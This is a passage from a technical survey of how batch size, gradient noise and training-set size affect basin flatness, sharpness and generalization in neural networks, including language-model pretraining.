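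Regularization, which favors some solutions for reasons other than how well they fit the data, can also help when training makes a single pass. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay could improve single-pass training, so the lack of benefit from noise isn't just due to every regularizer becoming useless.

### When data repeat

Noise has a clearer role when a network trains repeatedly on the same examples. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026), a method that adjusts batch size during training reached a lower training loss than small batches on repeated images. Small batches still had a lower test loss, so better optimization can't explain their advantage. The paper contrasts this result with its language-model experiments.

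Part of the advantage may come from SGD's bias, described in the fifth section, toward solutions where batch gradients fluctuate least. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) expresses this bias as a penalty for SGD with momentum coefficient β. Besides a term present in full-batch training, mini-batch noise adds approximately

η · β/[2(1 − β²)] · tr(Σ)/B

to the loss that training effectively minimizes. Here tr(Σ) is the total variance of the single-example gradients. With β = 0.9, the penalty is about 2.4η tr(Σ)/B, so increasing B from 64 to 512 makes it eight times weaker.

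If this penalty is what helps, adding it explicitly should work without random batches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites work by Geiping and colleagues in which full-batch gradient descent matched SGD once they penalized large batch gradients. Noise can therefore help when data is repeated without being necessary.

Vyas and colleagues recommend considering small batches when data are scarce, even if they leave some computing power idle. This is the opposite of the account's emphasis, because noise helps most when the training set is so small that training has to repeat examples. The number of passes matters as well as n, since long enough training repeats examples even from a large set.

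### Batch size in language-model pretraining

Language-model pretraining often uses each piece of text only once or a few times, and recent work on it treats batch size mainly as a question of efficiency. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains the standard model. Let G be the full gradient and H the Hessian. With the best learning rate for each batch size, a step achieves a fraction

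1/(1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

of the improvement possible without noise. If B_noise is 1,000, a batch of 100 achieves 9% of that improvement, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. The last batch uses 100 times as much data as the first for only 10 times the progress. The critical batch size is roughly where larger batches start to waste data in this way. Noise appears in this model only as a cost.

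Training runs on more data can use larger batches efficiently. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law measured by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size, above which efficiency suffers, is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. This is about 390,000 tokens when D is 1 billion and 3.4 million when D is 100 billion, so a hundred times more data allows batches almost nine times larger, with less gradient noise.

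The exponent is close to the upper end of Sclocchi and Wyart's range for their own critical batch size, but theirs is the batch size at which η/B stops controlling the final weights, while this one is the batch size beyond which extra data per step brings little further benefit. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final performance and also follows power laws in model size and data volume.

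The tolerable batch size also changes within a run. The Olmo-core paper describes an experiment by Merrill and colleagues that branched a training run into copies with different batch sizes and compared their losses after the same number of tokens. The critical batch size started small, grew rapidly and then levelled off. This supports starting with small batches and enlarging them later. A benefit from early noise could also explain the success of that schedule, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

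*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that, with careful tuning, small batches matched larger ones in pretraining under several optimizers and were less sensitive to the choice of settings. At very small batch sizes, even SGD without momentum or weight decay was competitive. The paper suggests this is because language-model training stays far from convergence, where a rough gradient estimate that takes little compute is good enough to make progress. It recommends the smallest batch that keeps the hardware working at full speed.

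## Do larger training sets lead to flatter minima?

Most of the evidence on flatness so far comes from networks trained on the same data with different batch sizes, learning rates or optimizers. Fan and colleagues instead varied the size of the training set and measured the basins around the solutions. Larger training sets usually led to smaller basins, and the networks in those basins did better on new data.

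### How to measure a basin

To estimate a basin's volume, Fan and colleagues start at the trained weights, pick a random direction and move along it until the training loss passes a threshold. If r is the distance covered and N is the number of weights, the volume is the average of rᴺ over all directions, multiplied by the volume of a ball of radius 1. They used 500 random directions per basin, which took 50,000 passes through the dataset. The threshold was a loss of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are much smaller.

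The estimate leaves out any part of the basin that a straight line from the solution can't reach without leaving the basin, so it understates the true volume. It also depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances, so one unusually flat direction can make a small basin look large. The main MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a distance 1% longer than another contributes 1.01²³⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, times as much to the estimate.

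Rescaling the layers can change the estimate too. If a rescaling multiplies N₁ weights by α and divides N₂ weights by α, the measured volume changes by a factor of α^(N₁−N₂). In the two-weight network of the sixth section, each layer has one weight, so the volume stays the same. The basins around (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are infinite, but the part of each that straight lines from that point can reach has an area of about 0.68. Fan and colleagues reduced this problem with filter normalization, which scales each random change by the size of the layer or filter it belongs to.

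They argue that these weaknesses matter little in practice because the basins differ so much in size. With only 50 directions, all the estimates fell but the trends stayed the same.

### Comparison on a small shared dataset

Fan and colleagues trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, from 60 images to all 60,000, and compared the solutions on the loss landscape defined by the same 60 images. All the networks had almost zero loss on those images. The network trained on only those 60 had the largest basin, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the network trained on the full set. On this shared landscape, training on more data therefore gave a sharper solution that generalized better.

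Other distances shrank along with the longest one. By most summaries of the distances, including the mean and the minimum, the network trained on 60 images was flatter at every threshold tested. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared on 50 images gave the same result. The difference was less clear for the swiss roll, a task in which a network separates two classes of points arranged in a spiral. On that task, the choice of threshold could change which basin looked larger.

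A likely reason for the difference is that training on 60 images can adjust every weight to make those 60 answers robust to weight changes, while training on 60,000 must find weights that work for all of them. Under the volume hypothesis, training on the small set never finds the better solution because its basin, although it also fits the 60 images, is tiny compared with the one training does find.

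The result depends on which dataset is used to compare the networks, since networks trained on little data don't fit a much larger dataset and so have no basin in its loss landscape. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on datasets of intermediate size. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained on exactly the dataset used for the comparison always had a larger basin than networks trained on more data.

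### Basins shrink on their own landscapes

Fan and colleagues also measured each network's basin volume on its own training data. On the image tasks, volume followed a power law as the training-set size, n, varied a thousandfold. Because the longest distance dominates the volume estimate, they express the law as a basin radius proportional to n^α, where α is negative. The table shows what their exponents imply for a thousandfold increase in data, along with test accuracy after training on 0.1% and 100% of each training set. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

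| Network and data | α | Radius with 1,000 times the data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, AdamW | −0.18 | 28% of original | 67.5% to 97.7% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | −0.14 | 37% | 68.1% to 97.9% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, SAM | −0.15 | 36% | 67.8% to 97.8% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5% to 99.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7% to 52.8% |
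| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0% to 75.5% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | −0.37 | 8% | 63.9% to 88.2% |

In 235,000 dimensions, reducing a basin's radius to 28% of its value divides its volume by about 10¹²⁹⁰⁰⁰. Most of the experiments used the AdamW optimizer, so the SGD row is an important check on an account of SGD. SGD's basins shrank a little more slowly with n than AdamW's, but they were generally smaller to begin with.

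The direction of the trend is more certain than the exponents. For the first network in the table, lowering the loss threshold to 0.01 changed α from −0.18 to −0.26, training for 5,000 epochs changed it to −0.21, and omitting filter normalization changed it to −0.09. The basin shrank as n grew in every case.

Fan and colleagues also tested SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and reported the same trend. But their full table of exponents gives identical values for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, including the exponent of −0.3747 and both test accuracies. This looks like a copying error, so the SVHN exponent is unusable. With 60,000 SVHN images, only two of the networks reached a low enough loss, which made the volumes small and erratic.

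### Where the pattern breaks

On the swiss roll and on arithmetic modulo 97, basin volume did not follow a power law. With enough data, training sometimes found solutions with smaller basins than those found with even more data. Volume varied no more between training-set sizes than between random seeds. The volume hypothesis could still hold if these small basins were numerous enough, but Fan and colleagues did not count them.

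Basins can also grow when the added examples are easy, because of the dilution described in the first section. Suppose a change in the weights gives one of five examples a loss of 0.5 and leaves the others near zero. The average loss is then 0.1, which is the threshold. Adding five more easy examples lowers the average to 0.05, so the weights can move farther before they leave the basin.

Fan and colleagues produced this effect by training on a version of MNIST with unequal numbers of each digit. With the weights fixed, the basin was larger on the full unbalanced set than on a small balanced subset. Outside this contrived case, adding data almost always shrank the basin around a given solution, and adding examples from outside the network's own training set often destroyed it.

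### Most narrow basins are bad

Even if good solutions can have narrow basins, experiments with deliberately bad solutions suggest that an algorithm should not seek narrow basins. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN with an added loss term that rewarded wrong answers on extra images. This network and a normally trained one both fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 97.1% for the normally trained network.

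The researchers measured the basins along 3,000 random directions, also with a threshold of 0.1. The basins around good solutions had at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the basins around bad ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, a 9% larger radius is enough to produce that ratio.

Fan and colleagues ran a similar test by adding mislabelled images to 6,000 examples from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. They measured the resulting basins on the original examples. Mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set were enough to shrink the basin noticeably, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs. Mislabelled images also shrank basins more than the same number of correctly labelled images did.

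This fits the linear model in the second section, where a new example changes the weights more if the network's prediction for it is further off. Most correctly labelled images are consistent with what the network has already learned, but the network has to fit wrong labels as exceptions. Both kinds of data can therefore produce sharper solutions, but only correct labels improve them.

SGD can also miss a good solution because the solution's basin is narrow. The visualization study trained networks to separate red and blue points arranged in rings. SGD found the circular boundary when the gap between the inner rings was wide. But a circle through a very narrow gap would have passed close to every point on both rings, and SGD instead found irregular boundaries that stayed farther from most points.

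### At a fixed size, flatter solutions still do better

These results don't contradict the batch-size experiments. Fan and colleagues repeated those experiments on MNIST with a fixed number of examples and found that larger batches led to smaller basins and lower test accuracy. SAM gave larger basins and slightly higher accuracy than AdamW, with the biggest gains on small swiss-roll datasets.

The relationship between flatness and accuracy depends on whether training-set size varies. Among networks trained on the same data, those in larger basins tend to be more accurate, but networks trained on more data have smaller basins and higher accuracy. Pooling results from different training-set sizes could therefore make sharpness appear to help accuracy, even if it hurts accuracy at every size.

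The relationship between flatness and accuracy at a fixed training-set size is also noisy. Fan and colleagues did 50 runs at each of several dataset sizes, changing only the random starting weights, and found that the strength of the relationship varied with the task and the amount of data. They suggest that flatness matters most when the training set is large enough to represent the task but small enough that runs still differ in accuracy.

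### Shrinking basins during delayed generalization

Basins can shrink during training even when n stays the same. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but learns to answer new examples only much later. Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 epochs, using a third of the data. The training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the basin volume fell steadily, even during the long period when test accuracy did not improve.

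A random walk that eventually reached a wide basin would increase the volume instead. Extended training on MNIST changed the volume only slightly, so longer training doesn't always shrink it.

*A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes that a sharper minimum may reflect a more complex learned function rather than overfitting. That could explain why networks trained on more images reach sharper minima, since they have more distinctions to make. The explanation fits grokking less well. Fan and colleagues cite compression experiments in which the network became simpler as it generalized, so sharpness in the weights can increase even when the learned rule is getting simpler.

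### Does the largest eigenvalue grow too?

Basin volume depends on the curvature in all directions, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures it only in the sharpest one. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that this eigenvalue usually rises during full-batch training, which the paper calls progressive sharpening. The rise stops at about 2/η, the stability limit from the fifth section.

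To remove that limit, they simulated gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, and sharpness rose more on larger subsets.

This experiment used cross-entropy loss, which makes sharpness at the end of training harder to compare across training-set sizes. With two classes, an example's contribution to the curvature includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. This factor drops from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so sharpness falls as the network grows confident. The minimum reached with a small training set may therefore look flat partly because the network's predictions have become very confident.

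Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, avoided this by using squared error. They analysed a deep linear network with one neuron per layer and showed that its final sharpness depends on the dataset's difficulty, Q, which is the squared length of the shortest linear rule that fits every label. For a linear model that starts at zero, Q equals the squared distance rᵀK⁻¹r from the second section, so adding an example that the model can fit never lowers Q.

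For a network with D layers of similar size, the predicted sharpness is

(σ₁²/n) Q^((D−1)/D)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs. The ratio σ₁²/n barely changes with n, so nearly all the growth comes from Q. The table gives averages over random two-class subsets of CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Difficulty Q | Predicted sharpness, 2 layers | Predicted sharpness, 5 layers |
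|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.4 | 5,243 | 16,391 |

A network with two weights shows why difficulty raises sharpness. If the network outputs the product uv and the correct answer is c, balanced weights are both √c, and the curvature across the valley is u² + v² = 2c. The curvature grows with the weights because a change in either weight is multiplied by the other. With two layers, the predicted sharpness is proportional to √Q, the distance that a linear model starting from zero would have to travel. In this model, the same feature of the data increases both the distance traveled and the sharpness of the minimum.

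The formula's predictions also correlated with measured sharpness outside the simple model, although the absolute values didn't match exactly. The correlation was 0.99 across random subsets of 300 CIFAR-10 images in a five-layer linear network of width 2,048, and 0.81 across subsets of 100 SVHN images in a four-layer network with a nonlinear activation. Each comparison held n fixed, which suggests that difficult examples cause the sharpening and that n matters because larger sets contain more of them.

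In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) derived a sharpness for linear networks with balanced layers that doesn't depend on training-set size. They point out that this disagrees with the experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

The theories may conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different ranges of n. Singh and colleagues assume at least as many examples as input coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, but the largest training set in the table has only 1,000 images. With fewer than 3,072 examples, a linear rule can usually fit each new label exactly, but its weight vector must grow longer to do so. With many more, no linear rule fits every noisy label, and the length of the best-fitting weight vector approaches a constant. Nonlinear networks can still fit every label with far more than 3,072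 examples, so their sharpness may keep growing.

Singh and colleagues found that sharpness depends on class balance rather than training-set size. In a network with L layers, sharpness is proportional to the largest class's share of the data raised to the power 1 − 1/L. With two layers, increasing that share from 10% to 40% doubles the sharpness. Small random subsets tend to be less balanced than the full dataset, which would make their solutions sharper and partly hide an effect of training-set size. The prediction held in a network with a nonlinear activation but failed on raw images, whose coordinates vary by very different amounts.

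### What the learning rate can hide

At ordinary learning rates, the stability limit may hide the effect of n on the largest eigenvalue. Suppose gradient flow would reach a sharpness of 50 on a small training set and 500 on a large one. Full-batch descent with η = 0.01 would hold the sharpness on the large set at about 200. With η = 0.1, it would hold both at about 20, which would hide the difference. The basin could still shrink in other directions as n grows.

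Gradient noise lowers sharpness further. Cohen and colleagues found that smaller batches led to lower sharpness, and that sharpness fell during most of training with cross-entropy loss and a batch size of 8. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* divides final sharpness into the minimum sharpness needed to solve the task and an extra amount that depends on the training algorithm. More data can raise the minimum sharpness even if noise keeps the extra amount small.

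### Language models become more fragile

Fan and colleagues did not test language models. The closest evidence for those comes from studies of how much a small weight change harms a model after different amounts of pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

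The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens. The test used the same kind of text for every model, so the models were compared on the same loss landscape. More pretraining also lowered perplexity before the noise was added, so perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose as the token count increased. With more noise, it began to rise at a lower token count.

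Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. The researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an openly released language model, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They saw no such decline over the same range in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, connected this fragility to curvature. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

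½‖Δ‖²κ

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. In models with 60 million weights, κ grew as pretraining increased from 12 to 192 billion tokens. The formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pretraining, so curvature doesn't describe the whole basin.

After pretraining on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 in a model trained with AdamW and 0.1 in one trained with SAM, which favors flat minima, at the same fine-tuning loss. The SAM models had similar or slightly worse loss before fine-tuning. As in the image experiments, more data made the solutions sharper, but flatter solutions had an advantage at a given amount of data.

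These results don't isolate training-set size, because a model trained on more tokens also takes more steps. The learning-rate schedule is another possible cause. Language-model training usually lowers the learning rate, η, towards the end, which raises the stability limit on sharpness, 2/η. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that sharpness rose as the learning rate fell in checkpoints from five language models. In SmolLM3-3B, fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations by a constant amount for pretraining checkpoints from before the learning rate began to drop, and by much more for later ones.

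The noise experiments control for part of this because every run lowered its learning rate to zero, but a longer run still spends more steps at low rates. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) also links low rates to narrow basins. In a model with 160 million weights, storing the weights in fewer bits moved them less after training at a low learning rate than at a higher one, but the resulting loss was higher.

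Sharpness can fall or level off during pretraining. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes an early phase in which models move from sharp regions to flatter ones. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), GPT-style models trained at a constant learning rate grew sharper until they reached the stability limit, then oscillated around it. At a constant rate, training on more tokens after that point may add little to the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

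### A Bayesian reason to expect sharper solutions

There is a general Bayesian reason why more data might favour narrower basins. With n training examples, the posterior probability of a weight setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where the loss L(w) is the average negative log-probability of the correct answers. Settings whose loss exceeds the basin's minimum by much more than 1/n therefore add little to the basin's total probability.

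Near the bottom, the volume with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. An ordinary bowl with N weights has λ = N/2, because its width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Directions that leave the loss unchanged reduce λ, so a small λ indicates a flat, simple solution. Setting ε to 1/n gives the basin a total probability proportional to exp(−nL)n^−λ. The negative logarithm of this is the free energy, for which the statistician Sumio Watanabe derived the approximation

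nL + λ log n

The basin with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only logarithmically, so with enough data a lower loss outweighs greater simplicity. The table compares a simple basin (L = 0.10, λ = 10) with a complex one (L = 0.05, λ = 50).

| Training examples | Free energy, simple basin | Free energy, complex basin |
|---|---|---|
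| 1,000 | 169 | 395 |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 961 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 5,576 |

The simple basin is more probable until n reaches about 7,100, after which the complex one is. If both basins fitted all the data perfectly, the simple one would be more probable at every n. In practice, a solution that fits 60 images perfectly makes errors on some of the next 60,000, so its loss on the larger set is positive. More data can therefore remove the advantage of a wide basin.

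The argument predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. SGD doesn't sample from a Bayesian posterior, and deriving an exponent such as −0.18 from the formula requires knowing how L and λ vary among a network's solutions. The loss tolerance of 1/n also shrinks as n grows, whereas Fan and colleagues kept their threshold fixed at 0.1. The narrowing they measured is therefore a change in the solutions and their landscapes, not just a stricter definition of a basin.

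### A longer journey to a narrower basin

If more data moves the weights farther and also narrows the basin, both changes weaken the PAC-Bayes bound of the sixth section, whose main term is proportional to

‖w − w₀‖²/(σ²n)

where σ is the amount of weight noise that the solution can tolerate. As an illustration, suppose σ shrinks at the same rate as the basin radius. The columns use the MNIST exponents measured with and without filter normalization, and the rows use the range of distance exponents that Nagarajan and Kolter found.

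| Growth in distance | Main term if σ ∝ n^−0.18 | Main term if σ ∝ n^−0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| n^0.25 | n^−0.14 | n^−0.33 |
| n^0.4 | n^0.16 | n^−0.03 |

With the noise in the first column, a thousand times as much data would cut the term to 38% of its value if distance grew slowly, but triple it if distance grew quickly. The noise in the second column is closer to what the bound requires, because the bound adds noise to the raw weights. With that noise, the term would fall to a tenth of its value if distance grew slowly and to about four fifths if it grew quickly.

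The calculation can't settle whether the bound improves with n, because the two sets of exponents come from different networks, optimizers and stopping rules. The basin radius also reflects the longest of 500 distances, while the bound requires a solution that tolerates noise in typical directions. The calculation does show that for the bound to improve, the exponents for the growth in distance and the shrinkage in radius must add up to less than 0.5.

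On CIFAR-10, the fully connected network's basin shrank as n^−0.34, so the guarantee would improve with more data only if the distance grew more slowly than n^0.16. Nagarajan and Kolter measured faster growth, so the guarantee would weaken with more data, even though the test accuracy of Fan and colleagues' network rose from 19.7% to 52.8%.
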